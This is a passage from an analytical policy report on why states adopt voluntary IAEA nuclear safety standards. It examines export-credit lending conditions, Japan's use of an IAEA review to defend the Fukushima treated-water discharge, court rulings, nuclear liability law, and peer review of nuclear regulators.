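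Under the Common Approaches, a lender compares each large project with international standards before deciding whether to support it. It starts with the World Bank Group's general environmental and social standards, then uses the Group's guidelines for the industry concerned. If the Group has no relevant guideline, the lender should use recognised standards for that industry. The examples include, "where appropriate", the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the relevant aspects of IAEA standards for nuclear power plants.

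The Common Approaches name the IAEA's standards, but only as an example of what a lender should use where general standards do not cover an issue. According to EXIM's guidelines, lenders need such standards because the World Bank Group's general standards do not address the safety problems specific to nuclear plants. The amendments that the OECD (2024) secretariat proposed in March 2024 would keep the wording on nuclear standards and only renumber the paragraph.

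The Common Approaches are themselves non-binding. As an OECD recommendation, they are a political commitment to apply another voluntary instrument. In exceptional cases a lender may support a project that fails to meet the standards if it reports its reasons to the other members' export lenders. Having to explain an exception to them is the main deterrent. The OECD secretariat found that members applied the rules in a generally uniform way to the 487 projects they reviewed between 2017 and 2021, but it relied on the lenders' own reports and made no separate finding on nuclear projects.

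All OECD members have accepted the Common Approaches, including the United States, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. No other country, including China and Russia, had done so by March 2024. The OECD has invited China to meetings on the subject, but its list of invited non-members does not include Russia.

### The World Bank's return to nuclear power

The World Bank lends to developing countries, including many that might want a first reactor, but it has made only one nuclear loan, $40 million in 1959 for the Garigliano plant in Italy, according to Nuclear News' *World Bank and IAEA partnership at one year* (2026). It formally banned such lending in 2013 and lifted the ban in June 2025.

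The bank signed an agreement with the IAEA the same month. The agency will help it build nuclear knowledge, support longer operation of existing plants in developing countries, and speed up the development of small modular reactors (World Bank, 2025). The agreement mostly gives the bank access to expertise it lacks, much as the agency helps regulators in countries new to nuclear power, and none of these terms is a condition for lending.

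Other statements suggest that a condition will follow. The World Bank's *Nuclear Energy* page describes the partnership as a way to "draw on IAEA standards", and lists robust legal frameworks and independent regulators among the requirements of a credible nuclear programme. Lauren Culver, an energy specialist at the World Bank, told an IAEA workshop for development banks in Vienna in January 2026 that the bank wanted to establish its ability to finance projects "aligned with IAEA standards", according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is a looser commitment than EXIM's list of documents.

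No new loan had become public by early December 2026. The bank had held exploratory talks with Eskom, South Africa's state power utility, about new reactors, but in late November the government was only starting a public consultation on whether to buy them, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). A US congressman mentioned at a hearing that a new World Bank trust fund for nuclear assistance had received its first contribution, according to IANS's *Ajay Banga makes nuclear energy World Bank priority*.

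Even when lending starts, it may have little effect on national rules. The bank offers newcomers mainly advice, and it discusses financing in connection with countries that already have nuclear programmes. Those countries also have regulators, so requiring one would change little. Similarly, the European Investment Bank, the European Union's lender, approved €800 million in July 2026 to refurbish a reactor at Romania's Cernavoda plant, which already supplies about a fifth of the country's electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *European Investment Bank agrees to Cernavoda refurb loan* (2026).

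### What a borrower might gain

Suppose a newcomer country can borrow $5 billion at one percentage point less if it adopts IAEA standards and staffs a regulator to apply them. It repays the loan in equal yearly parts over 22 years.

| Item | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Interest saved in the first year | One percentage point on the full $5 billion | $50 million |
| Interest saved over 22 years | The saving shrinks as the debt does; no discounting | $575 million |
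| Writing the rules | Consultants and translation, paid once | $10 million |
| Staffing the regulator | 360 people at $60,000 each | $21.6 million a year |

The example uses the 360 people that Bangladesh's regulator estimated it would need, but the salary and the cost of writing the rules are guesses. The loan matches the upper figure that an American lender has mentioned to the Philippines. A non-nuclear World Bank loan to South Africa in July 2026 carried an interest rate 1.35 percentage points above a standard dollar benchmark, according to SAnews' *SA, World Bank sign $1.5bn loan to support infrastructure reforms* (2026). The example assumes that a borrower without the standards would pay 2.35 points above the benchmark.

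On these figures, the saving on the loan covers the cost of the rules within months. The total saving would also cover the regulator's wages for about 26 years, although a reactor may run for 60. From the 14th year of repayment, the yearly saving is smaller than the wage bill. If the interest rates differed by only a quarter of a point, the saving would be $12.5 million in the first year and would never cover the wages.

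Most of the wage bill isn't really a cost of adopting IAEA standards, because a country with a reactor needs inspectors whatever rules they apply. But a government short of money could spend $10 million on the rules, leave most of the posts empty and still borrow at the lower rate. Lenders who read only the regulations would then be rewarding compliance that exists only on paper. EXIM's guidelines reduce this risk somewhat because they cover the regulator's qualifications and staffing, which EXIM assesses partly by using reports from IAEA review missions.

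How much a government gains by accepting the standards also depends on its other options for borrowing. The gain is as large as the value of the whole project if nobody else will lend, and zero if another lender offers the same rate without the condition.

The Philippines is weighing such alternatives. In October 2026 its energy department said the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender, had mentioned support of up to $5 billion for up to 25 years, according to the Daily Tribune's *PHL explores $5B US financing for nuclear power push* (2026). The department had also met Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, and Canadian, Japanese and South Korean firms to discuss technology and financing. Meanwhile, it was pushing to get the country's nuclear regulator fully working.

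That behaviour is consistent with lenders' demands mattering, but it is weak evidence that they do, because the Philippines needs a working regulator to license a plant however it pays for one. Gulf News' *$5-billion US loan to support Philippine nuclear power drive* reports that nobody has signed anything and that the money would go to private companies. The first American money could arrive before the regulator is ready, because EXIM checks projects much less thoroughly when it finances only feasibility studies and design work.

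### Loans from outside the OECD

Of the five countries whose regulators wrote accounts for the IAEA, only the UAE bought its latest reactors from an OECD member. The other four bought from Russia or China, so the OECD's lending rules, the Common Approaches, did not apply to any export credit from the vendor's government. All four still made some use of international standards, so the OECD's rules are unlikely to be the main reason they did.

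The lender explanation could still hold in two ways. A government might adopt the standards early to keep its choice of lender open, which is plausible for Türkiye, since it wrote its rules before it knew who would sell it a reactor. Or the Russian loans might contain conditions of their own. Russia is lending Bangladesh most of the cost of Rooppur and is doing the same for Egypt at El Dabaa, where Rosatom is building four reactors (Abayomi 2026, *World Bank Funding Shift Opens Door for Africa's Small Nuclear Plants*). It is unclear whether either loan agreement mentions IAEA standards, though Russia, as both vendor and lender, would have reasons to include them. Akkuyu is different because the Russian-owned company building the plant will also own it, and the Turkish government did not have to borrow to pay for it.

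The Bangladeshi regulator's shortage of staff did not stop the Rooppur project, whatever the project agreement contains. A lender applying EXIM's current guidelines would have struggled to conclude that this regulator had demonstrated its qualifications. Russia may have been less concerned because its own regulator's support organisation was doing much of the review, but that organisation's involvement is a reason to trust Russian experts and provides little evidence about Bangladesh's rules.

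Borrowers may also be gaining other sources of finance. In November 2026 the New Development Bank, founded by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, lent Uzbekistan $300 million for the first phase of a low-carbon energy project that includes nuclear power. Trend's *NDB provides $300M loan to Uzbekistan for low-carbon energy projects* mentions no safety conditions, although a short news report would probably leave them out. Each additional lender makes it harder for any one of them to insist on a standard that the borrower finds expensive.

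Lenders' demands thus seem to explain less than EXIM's terms suggest. They can give a state that wants American, French or Korean credit a reason to adopt IAEA standards, perhaps sooner or more completely, but they do not explain why states that borrow elsewhere adopt the same standards.

### One project or the whole rulebook

Some conditions apply only to the operation that receives help. IAEA standards, for example, bind the projects the agency assists. Under the Statute of the IAEA, that help can include materials, services, equipment, facilities or information. According to IAEA slides (2024), the standards also bind states that wish to enter into project agreements with the agency. If the agency helped a country obtain fuel for a research reactor, the standards would bind the country at that reactor but remain voluntary at its hospitals and at any power plant built without the agency's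 help.

The Common Approaches also apply to individual projects. The lender examines the plant, checks that it complies with local law, and recognises the buyer country's sovereign right to make decisions about the plant. A state can satisfy such a lender without changing its general regulations, for example by listing the rules for a single project, as Türkiye did for Akkuyu.

A lender's technical conditions may apply only to the plant it finances, but its conditions on institutions, such as EXIM's requirements for the regulator, probably have wider effects. National law determines a regulator's independence and powers, and a government can hardly make it independent for one reactor but not for another. If a government passes a law to meet these requirements and obtain a loan, the same regulator oversees every other licence holder, and the law stays in force after the loan is repaid unless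 parliament changes it.

Loans tied to national policy could have the broadest effect. South Africa's World Bank loan of July 2026 supports reforms in electricity, freight transport and water, including stronger regulatory oversight of water services. The deputy president told parliament that the money was not for individual infrastructure projects (Pillay, 2026, *Deputy President Paul Mashatile Clarifies How South Africa Will Spend R25 Billion*). At the Vienna workshop, officials discussed using loans of this type to help countries join nuclear treaties and write safety commitments into national law. The World Bank normally pays out such a loan once the government has taken the agreed measures, so it could get a nuclear law passed but would have little influence over its enforcement.

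## Japan's use of IAEA standards to defend the Fukushima water discharge

Japan asked the IAEA to check its plan for the contaminated water at Fukushima mainly because it wanted other people to accept a decision that many of them feared. A need for outside expertise or pressure from lenders explains little of the request, since Japan has decades of nuclear experience and needed no foreign loan to deal with the water. The case is therefore a good test of whether following a non-binding standard gives a state legitimacy. It also raises the question of how much the standard would help if the dispute went to court.

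### The water and the review

A tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in March 2011, and the cores of three reactors melted. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has pumped in water ever since to cool the damaged fuel. This water becomes contaminated, as do the groundwater and rain that seep into the buildings. TEPCO filters the water through its Advanced Liquid Processing System (ALPS), which targets 62 radioactive substances. ALPS cannot remove carbon-14 or tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that is part of the water molecule. By March 2021, more than 1.25 million tonnes of water stood in tanks at the site.

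In April 2021, after considering five options, including injecting the treated water underground and releasing it as vapour, the Japanese government decided to release it into the Pacific over about 30 years. Under the plan, TEPCO dilutes the water with seawater until it contains less than 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre, about a seventh of the World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) The water then flows through a tunnel to a point one kilometre offshore. TEPCO may release at most 22 trillion becquerels of tritium a year.

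Japan asked the IAEA for a safety review soon after announcing the discharge policy, and the two signed terms of reference on 8 July 2021. The agency set up a task force of its own staff and outside experts from 11 countries, including China, Russia, South Korea and the Marshall Islands. The outside experts did not represent their governments. Over two years the task force made five visits and compared the plan with IAEA standards on subjects such as discharges, environmental impact and monitoring, while laboratories tested samples of the water.

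The review also dealt with technical weaknesses. TEPCO had based its list of radioactive substances in the water on the assumption that the fuel had cooled for only 30 days, although the reactors had been shut down for more than a decade. At the time of the first visit, in February 2022, TEPCO was changing the assumption to 12 years, which would remove many short-lived substances from the list. The task force had noticed that TEPCO routinely measured only some of the substances it listed, and the change would also address this concern (IAEA, 2022). Even an experienced operator may therefore have learned something from the review, though TEPCO could have made the change without it.

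The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, handed the final report to Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, on 4 July 2023. The IAEA concluded that Japan's approach was "consistent with relevant international safety standards" and that the discharge would have a negligible radiological impact on people and the environment. TEPCO began releasing water on 24 August.

The task force returned five times between October 2023 and December 2025. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the published reports from these visits all said the task force had found nothing inconsistent with the standards. NEI Magazine reported that the task force reached the same conclusion in December 2025, and that IAEA staff at the plant found tritium levels in the first 19 batches were far below Japan's limits.

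TEPCO started its 25th release on 26 October 2026, with about 7,800 tonnes of water containing 1.4 trillion becquerels of tritium, according to People's Daily's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026). That is roughly 180,000 becquerels per litre, so TEPCO has to dilute the water about 120-fold to meet its limit. TEPCO planned eight releases for the fiscal year, and eight of this size would use about half the annual tritium allowance.

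### Why Japan wanted an outside benchmark

Japan's own regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), also examined the plan and found in July 2022 that the effect on people and the environment would be minimal, with no measurable effect across borders. The NRA's approval was enough to license the discharge, but other governments have no say in how the NRA works and could suspect it of putting Japanese interests first. TEPCO was in an even weaker position to reassure them because its reactors had melted down.

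The IAEA could offer standards that the objecting countries had helped to write, since China, Russia and South Korea are all members. It could also send its own inspectors and test its own samples. Japanese officials intended to use the results to explain the discharge at home and abroad, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association.

Arjun Makhijani, an American nuclear specialist who advised Pacific governments on the discharge, was more critical of Japan's motive. In RNZ's *PIF panelist hits back at IAEA 'Fukushima is safe' decision* (2023), he argued that Japan had wanted the IAEA's "imprimatur" for something it had already decided to do. A government can sincerely believe its plan is safe and still seek a reviewer whose approval others will respect.

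Japan could decide when to ask for an IAEA review and what it should cover, because the agency's Statute lets it apply its standards to a state's activities at that state's request. But Japan couldn't control the findings, and a critical report would have been very damaging. A government with serious doubts about its plan would probably not have taken that risk.

### Whether other countries accepted the finding

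South Korea's government changed its position most clearly. In 2021 it was considering a legal challenge to the discharge, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Japan's Decision* (2021) noted. In July 2023, days after the IAEA report, it said the discharge would be safe if Japan followed the plan. It cited the IAEA review, but also its own data and its inspection of the plant that May, according to Islands Business' *Seoul back Fukushima water plan, PIF panelist hits back at IAEA decision* (2023).

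South Korean politics probably contributed more to this change than the IAEA's finding did. The country's new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, took office in May 2022 and wanted better relations with Japan. His government already had political grounds to accept the discharge, and the IAEA's review gave it a respectable reason to do so.

South Korean citizens were harder to reassure. In a Gallup Korea survey of about 1,000 adults in late June 2023, just before the report came out, 78% said they were worried about contaminated seafood. The survey cannot show whether the report changed anyone's mind, but it shows how far the government's position was from public opinion. The government kept its ban on fishery products from eight Japanese prefectures, which dates from September 2013 and so was not a response to the discharge.

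The finding had little visible effect in China. A Chinese expert had served on the task force, but China banned all Japanese seafood on the day the discharge began. Hong Kong and Macao also restricted imports, and Russia followed, according to ASIL's *Reasserting the Role of Science*.

China's later decisions suggest that its ban on Japanese seafood depended on more than safety. In September 2024, China and Japan agreed to extend the IAEA's monitoring so that other countries, including China, could take their own samples. China reopened its market in June 2025 to seafood from all but ten prefectures. Taking its own samples seems to have given China a way to relax the ban when it wanted to. It stopped the trade again that November, during a dispute over remarks about Taiwan by Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The IAEA task force found no breach of the standards in either May or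 December 2025, so the radiological evidence doesn't explain the reversal.

Pacific island states had more reason to worry about the ocean itself. Their regional body, the Pacific Islands Forum (PIF), appointed a panel of independent scientists, including Makhijani. Its fact sheet, *Japanese Discharge of Nuclear Wastewater* (2023), described the IAEA as an organisation "whose main objective is to promote nuclear energy". That is a fair reason for caution, because the agency both promotes nuclear energy and sets safety standards, while telling states to keep promotion and regulation apart.

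After the report's release, Grossi travelled to the region and met Forum leaders. The Cook Islands' prime minister, Mark Brown, said they would study the report before deciding on a position, according to ThePrint's *UN nuclear watchdog briefs Pacific Islands amid Fukushima water discharge concern*. Fiji's prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, later accepted the agency's conclusions, but other leaders in the region remained opposed.

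Japan also had trouble convincing some of its own citizens. In August 2026, the national federation of fishing cooperatives still opposed discharging the water without the understanding of fishermen and the public, according to *Fukushima nuclear wastewater discharge marks three years amid concerns* (2026), a nuclear-news repost of a Chinese state media report.

The review seems to have helped most with governments that were undecided or already wanted good relations with Japan. It may also have prevented wider opposition, though this is impossible to observe. It did not persuade governments that had other reasons to object, or people who already distrusted TEPCO and the IAEA.

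### The question the review left out

Another objection is that the IAEA never judged whether Japan should discharge the water. The agency's own principles require an activity that creates radiation risks to bring an overall benefit. This requirement, known as justification, covers economic and social effects as well as radiation. The IAEA reviewed only the method Japan had already chosen. CGTN (2023), a Chinese state media outlet, reported similar complaints that the agency had been unable to examine other options.

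The Pacific panel questioned whether the discharge was justified at a meeting with Japanese officials on 31 May and 1 June 2023. It relied on the IAEA guide GSG-8, which advises governments to weigh the expected benefits to individuals and society against the harm. In its *Note on the dialogue between Japan and the PIF Expert Panel* (2023), the Government of Japan cited a second guide, GSG-9, under which justification applies to a practice as a whole and not to individual aspects of it, "such as discharges". Japan took the practice to be the decommissioning of the whole plant, which it considered essential to rebuilding the region. It also argued that the guide did not require a benefit for every country.

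This is a reasonable reading of GSG-9, but the IAEA generally treated the wider decommissioning of the plant as outside its review. If justification depends on the whole project and the review covered only the discharge, the IAEA did not check Japan's reasoning on that point.

The discharge has also freed little space so far for other work, which is the benefit Japan claims for it. By August 2026 stored water had fallen by only 7.6%, to 1.243 million tonnes (Ziegler, 2026, *Trotz Einleitung ins Meer lagern in Fukushima Daiichi noch 1,243 Millionen Tonnen*). TEPCO had released about 173,000 tonnes by then, so new contaminated water must have replaced roughly 70,000 tonnes of it. A slow start is consistent with a 30-year plan.

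*Response of four Pacific Islands Forum Independent Expert Panel members* (2023) accepts Japan's focus on decommissioning for the sake of argument, but says another method would serve decommissioning better. The panel had proposed using the treated water to make concrete for structures that few people would touch, such as tsunami barriers. Tritium's radiation travels only a few thousandths of a millimetre in concrete, and about 97% of the tritium would decay within 60 years. According to the panel, making concrete would empty the tanks sooner and keep the tritium out of the sea. Japanese officials had informally objected that the water was too salty and that some would evaporate during production. The panel thought both problems were minor or solvable, and complained that Japan had never seriously analysed the idea.

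It is unclear whether concrete would have been much safer. Using a model, Japan estimated that the discharge would add no more than 0.00026 becquerels of tritium per litre at the edge of an area 490 by 270 kilometres, nearly 400 times below the low end of the natural range in seawater. If that estimate is roughly right, concrete could have prevented very little radiation exposure. However, the panel disputed the quality of TEPCO's impact assessment, especially its treatment of how radioactive substances build up in marine life.

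The panel's objection about who should decide is harder to answer with measurements. Japan had weighed the overall benefit to "society" against the harm. The panel replied that if the whole Pacific region counted as one society, its other governments should have had a say. An IAEA standard can set a dose limit, but it provides no method for weighing a benefit to people in Fukushima against the worries of people in Palau.

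Grossi answered the wider criticism in his *Director General's Foreword* to the IAEA's 2023 report. He wrote that Japan had asked for the review after deciding to discharge the water, and that this was a national decision which the report neither recommended nor endorsed. Makhijani conceded that this was legally correct. But he thought the agency had more influence than it admitted, because going ahead would have been unacceptable if the IAEA had said a better option existed.

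The IAEA has no authority to choose Japan's policy, but Japan gained politically from the agency's safety finding, which many people would take as approval of the policy itself. A more cautious reading is that the discharge is safe by IAEA standards and that Japan remains responsible for choosing it over the alternatives.

The exchange also shows that relying on standards can constrain a state. According to the panel, Japanese officials at first named GSG-9 and another guide as those they had considered. Once Japan had based its case on IAEA standards, it could not easily dismiss GSG-8, and it accepted in its written reply that the guide was relevant.

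### Disputes between states

A neighbour that still objects may go to an international court and argue that the state breached its duty of due diligence. A state can meet that duty even if significant harm occurs across the border, and can breach it by being careless, so the court would probably compare the state's conduct with international standards.

The International Court of Justice considered such standards in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), in which Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills on the river that forms their border. The Court held that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and to exercise a certain vigilance in enforcing them. A state that adopts rules without enforcing them therefore has a poor defence, because it has met only half of the duty.

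The Court also held that the two states had to take the non-binding recommendations of international technical bodies into account, so that their own rules were compatible with them. This duty rested on a treaty, which limits the ruling's support for following non-binding standards in general. Article 41 of the 1975 Statute of the River Uruguay requires both countries to make their rules in keeping with the guidelines and recommendations of such bodies, where relevant. The Court was more cautious about general international law, which it found requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project risks significant harm across a border, but does not specify what the assessment must contain.

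The Court compared the mill's technology with a European Union reference document on best available techniques. The technology met that benchmark, which helped Uruguay, and the Court found that Uruguay had not breached its duty to prevent pollution. Meeting the benchmark did not help Uruguay on procedure, however, and the Court found that it had failed to notify Argentina properly before authorising the mills.

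The Court's 2025 climate opinion relies less on the wording of one treaty. It accepted that non-binding norms could be a source of standards for due diligence, and treated such standards as one factor among several, including scientific information, a state's capabilities, precaution, risk assessment, and notification and consultation. Following a standard is therefore evidence of care, but a state could still fall short on the other factors.

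Japan's position would also depend partly on the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires its parties, including Japan, to take account of internationally agreed rules, standards and recommended practices when they regulate pollution from land. An article in China Daily (2023) applied this clause to the discharge, but argued that the IAEA's conclusions were only a reference and that Japan still had to carry out a proper environmental impact assessment.

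*The implementation of the environmental impact assessment in Fukushima contaminated water discharge* (2024), by scholars at two Chinese universities, argues that meeting IAEA standards would not fulfil the convention's separate duty to assess effects on the marine environment. It argues that this duty requires more than measuring some of the radioactive substances in the water, and that the phrase "as far as practicable" gives little latitude to a country as developed as Japan.

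The scholars are right that the two duties differ, but their conclusion that Japan broke the convention is less well supported. TEPCO had submitted a radiological impact assessment to the NRA in November 2021, and the IAEA had reviewed it. The scholars also need to show that Japan had reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution, which is what triggers the duty. They rely mainly on the scale of the discharge, and partly on an arbitral ruling on the South China Sea that China itself rejects. Japan's best answer would be the low doses that the IAEA reported.

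No state appears to have taken Japan to an international court over the discharge, so the value of IAEA standards as a legal defence remains untested. They would probably help Japan most in arguing that the discharge causes no significant harm, and least in arguing that it consulted its neighbours properly. It is easier to predict that a state that departed from the standards without a good reason would give its opponent a ready-made argument that it had been careless.

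### Challenges in national courts

Objectors can also ask a national court to cancel a licence. In May 2013 India's Supreme Court decided such a case, *G. Sundarrajan v. Union of India*, about two Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in the state of Tamil Nadu. The plant had drawn large protests after the Fukushima accident. The petitioner argued, among other things, that the plant should not start until the operator had carried out 17 safety recommendations that followed a post-Fukushima review.

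The Court refused to stop the plant. The judges reviewed the codes of India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board and the related IAEA standards, and accepted the experts' view that the plant was safe. They left the decision on whether to use nuclear power to the government and parliament. They also issued 15 directions, one of which required final clearance from the regulator before the plant could operate.

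Following international standards helps a government or operator defend a licence in court. Judges cannot easily evaluate a reactor design themselves, but they can ask whether the regulator applied recognised rules. If the regulator's code follows international standards, opponents will find it harder to argue that the regulator made it up to suit the project.

The judgment is only one case, though, and the Court might have reached the same result from the Indian codes and approvals alone. The Court's use of IAEA standards was also somewhat selective in effect. It relied on the regulatory board's judgment even though the board answered to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also headed the government department responsible for building nuclear plants. That arrangement fits poorly with the IAEA's call for an independent regulator.

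The IAEA left the decision to release the water to Japan's government, just as the Indian Court left the decision to have nuclear power to India's. In both cases the standards helped the government defend how it was carrying out its policy, but it had to defend the policy itself in other ways.

### Claims for nuclear damage

Complying with IAEA standards is no defence against compensation claims for nuclear damage, and it does not reduce what a nuclear plant's operator owes. Two families of treaties govern such claims, one based on the Paris Convention of 1960 and the other on the Vienna Convention of 1963. Both make the operator liable without fault, so a claimant has to prove the damage and show that a nuclear incident at the plant caused it, but not that the operator did anything wrong.

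The exceptions are narrow and mostly concern events such as war and insurrection. In return for this strict rule, the treaties generally allow states to cap the operator's liability, and require the operator to carry insurance or other financial cover. They also direct claims to the operator alone, so victims normally cannot sue the company that designed or built the reactor. Vendors therefore have little need of a standard as a legal defence either, which may be one reason they have asked so little of their customers' regulators.

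Japan's own law also makes operators liable without fault and sets no cap. TEPCO's payments over the discharge show how little money an operator can save by complying with safety standards. By 5 August 2026 it had paid 96.7 billion yen (roughly $600 million) on about 1,100 claims, according to nuclear-news. Claimants include fishermen and businesses that had to suspend or reduce their work. The payments covered the economic effects of public fear and foreign import bans, even though the IAEA had repeatedly found the discharge consistent with its standards.

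Legal defence is therefore a plausible reason for a government to adopt IAEA standards if it expects a dispute with a neighbour or a challenge to a licence. Adopting them does not protect an operator against claims for nuclear damage, except by making an accident less likely. Even for governments, legal defence was probably a secondary reason in most cases. Türkiye and the UAE both turned to IAEA standards before the *Pulp Mills* judgment, and neither country's regulator mentions lawsuits among its reasons.

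## Peer review of nuclear regulators

The IAEA organises reviews in which regulators from other countries examine a country's nuclear safety rules. These reviews are more routine than scrutiny by courts or neighbouring governments, which examine the rules only when there is something to dispute. The prospect of a review may lead a regulator to adopt IAEA standards even without threats or offers of money. But a state normally decides for itself whether to host a review, so the states that do well may be the ones that wanted to reform anyway.

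### How a review works

The IAEA launched its main scheme for reviewing regulators, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), in 2006. An IRRS mission examines a country's nuclear safety laws and the work of its regulator, while other IAEA services review individual plants. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) set out the procedure.

A government usually requests a mission two or three years ahead. The IAEA may suggest one but cannot require it. The government can ask to leave some subjects out. Germany's two most recent missions, for example, did not cover transport, radiation sources, or public and medical exposure, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

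The state then assesses itself. The regulator, and any other agency that regulates nuclear or radiation safety, answers questions drawn from IAEA standards about whether rules exist and whether anyone uses them. The assessment can take nine months or longer and ends with an action plan listing the shortcomings the state found and how it means to fix them. The reviewers receive all this material at least two months before they travel, and the IAEA can postpone the mission if it is too poor to review.

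The team typically has 12 to 21 members, led by a senior regulator from another state, and the visit lasts nine to 15 days. Nobody from the host country may join the team, although the IAEA consults the host about who will be on it. The reviewers read documents, interview officials and watch the host's inspectors at work. When they interview licence holders, they prefer the regulator out of the room. Under the guidelines, the team leader should stress that the mission is not an inspection or an audit.

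The team's report contains three kinds of finding, and the reviewers have to tie each one to IAEA standards:

- A recommendation means that the state falls short of an IAEA Safety Requirement, because a rule is missing or incomplete or because the state does not apply it properly.
- A suggestion is an improvement that the state should consider. It may rest on a Safety Guide, which is itself only advice.
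- A good practice is an arrangement better than those the reviewers generally see elsewhere.

The host can correct factual errors in the draft report but cannot change the recommendations. The IAEA publishes the final report after 90 days unless the host asks to keep it restricted. Some hosts publish sooner. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority received its latest mission report on 6 May 2026 and had posted it by 13 May (*2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026).

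A smaller team normally returns after two to four years to check progress. It closes a finding if the state has dealt with it, or has made progress and the team is confident that it will finish. Otherwise the finding stays open. The follow-up team uses the edition of each standard that applied at the time of the first visit. The review therefore gives a regulator little reason to adopt a newer edition before the next full mission, which ideally comes ten years after the last. The state decides whether to act on any of the findings.

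### How many findings states act on

*Sharing Lessons Learned from Peer Review Services to Enhance Nuclear Safety* dates the IAEA's 100th mission to September 2018. The IAEA later expected to reach 150 by the end of 2024. Many states have hosted more than one mission. The hosts include Britain, China, Japan, the UAE and all 27 members of the European Union, so at least 31 states have taken part.

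The European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2022) gives the broadest figure on follow-up. Follow-up teams that visited EU countries between 2015 and 2019 closed around 86% of the recommendations and suggestions from the initial missions. The Commission took this as a sign that peer review improves nuclear safety overall.

The figure is of limited use because it covers only EU states that had a follow-up mission in those five years. It also combines recommendations with suggestions, although a state can ignore suggestions and still meet every IAEA requirement, and it counts a minor gap in a procedure the same as a shortage of inspectors. Some closed findings may have been unfinished, since the guidelines let a team close a finding based on progress. For example, Nuclear Engineering International's *Spain advances nuclear safety framework* reports that Spain had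 adequately addressed 12 recommendations and 20 suggestions, but some were still in progress.

Three later follow-ups give separate figures for recommendations and suggestions. The German figures come from Nuclear Engineering International, the British figures from *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* in World Nuclear News, and the Belgian figures from *IAEA Review Finds Belgium Strengthening Nuclear Safety Framework Amid Policy Shift* on Devdiscourse, a news aggregator.

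| Country | Full mission | Follow-up | Recommendations closed | Suggestions closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2019 | 2023 | 6 of 6 | 23 of 25 |
| United Kingdom | 2019 | 2024 | 19 of 24 | 10 of 19 |
| Belgium | 2023 | 2026 | 8 of 17 | 14 of 15 |

Together, these three countries closed 33 of 47 recommendations (70%) and 47 of 59 suggestions (80%). Three countries are too few to show a trend, and Belgium's results differed considerably from these combined rates. It had carried out nearly all the suggestions, which are optional improvements, but fewer than half of the recommendations, which are changes needed to meet IAEA requirements.

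Operators of nuclear plants seem to act on findings faster than regulators. The IAEA also reviews plants, usually with a follow-up visit 18 months later. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* reports that by the follow-up visit, operators had resolved, or were making satisfactory progress on, over 95% of the issues. That is a looser measure, because it counts work still under way. But an operator can often change its own procedures, whereas a regulator may have to wait for a ministry or parliament. Of the 405 recommendations that IRRS teams made on 28 missions to EU countries between 2015 and 2019, 81 concerned government responsibilities.

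### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

States also review one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires its parties to separate the regulation of nuclear energy from its promotion. Each party must report on its safety programme, submit the report to the other parties for review, and take an active part in reviewing their reports. According to the IAEA (2024), the treaty's duties are based largely on principles from a 1993 IAEA publication. But these duties are general, such as having adequate staff and money, and the treaty does not make IAEA standards themselves binding. It has no sanctions, and the IAEA calls it an "incentive-based" agreement.

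The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety held their tenth review meeting in Vienna in April 2026. The convention's *Summary Report* (2026) states that the parties sent one another 5,481 written questions beforehand, of which 79 went unanswered. During the first week, they met in seven groups, each of which included countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. Each group discussed its members' reports and agreed a review of each country by consensus. Together, the groups identified 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions.

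National reports are also supposed to cover what the state has done about the findings of peer review missions, which lets other governments ask about an IRRS recommendation that the host has neglected. The need for consensus probably softens the result, though, since the country under review is one of those that must agree.

Many parties did less than the treaty requires. Of the 98 parties, 11 did not attend, 13 submitted no report and 33 asked no written questions. None of the 13 that failed to report has a nuclear power plant, which limits the effect on safety. Bangladesh is more worrying because it is building its first plant and was one of three parties that did not answer the questions they received. Its regulator is so short of staff that it may not have had anyone to write the answers.

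There have long been doubts about whether these meetings change anything. GAO's *Nuclear Safety*, a 1997 report by the office that audits US government programmes for Congress, found it unclear how peer pressure would bring about change, though the parties had not yet held their first review meeting. When GAO surveyed the parties in 2010, they counted the duties to set up a strong, independent regulator and to write a national report among the treaty's most useful contributions. Governments have a reason to speak well of a treaty they have joined, but their answers suggest that some of the benefit comes from preparing for the review.

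The Convention's reviews cover far more countries than IRRS missions do and take place about every three years, but each country gets only part of a week's discussion, based mainly on its own report. An IRRS team can compare the rules with what inspectors do, so it has a better chance of noticing when rules are followed only on paper, although it makes few site visits and the host knows about them in advance.

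### How a review could lead to adoption

A state can most easily avoid a recommendation by writing the IAEA requirement into its national rules before the team arrives. A state that gets a recommendation anyway can usually close it the same way. Of the 405 recommendations to EU countries, 98 concerned regulations and guides, more than any other subject. Peer review can therefore influence the content of a country's rules as well as the powers and organisation of its regulator.

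One documented example is the UAE's rules on fines, which the cabinet issued after two IRRS teams had asked for them. But the regulator was already planning these rules, so the reviews seem to have kept pressure on it to carry out a delayed plan.

Reviews may also have led governments to reorganise their regulators. The European Commission lists Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Portugal as having done so between 2017 and 2022. Their aims included strengthening the regulator's independence and responding to IRRS recommendations, but the Commission does not say which aim applied to which country. Portugal reorganised its regulator in 2018, before its 2022 mission, so it was not responding to that mission's findings, though it may have been preparing for the visit. The other five acted after hosting a mission, so the reviews may have influenced them, but the timing alone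 does not prove it.

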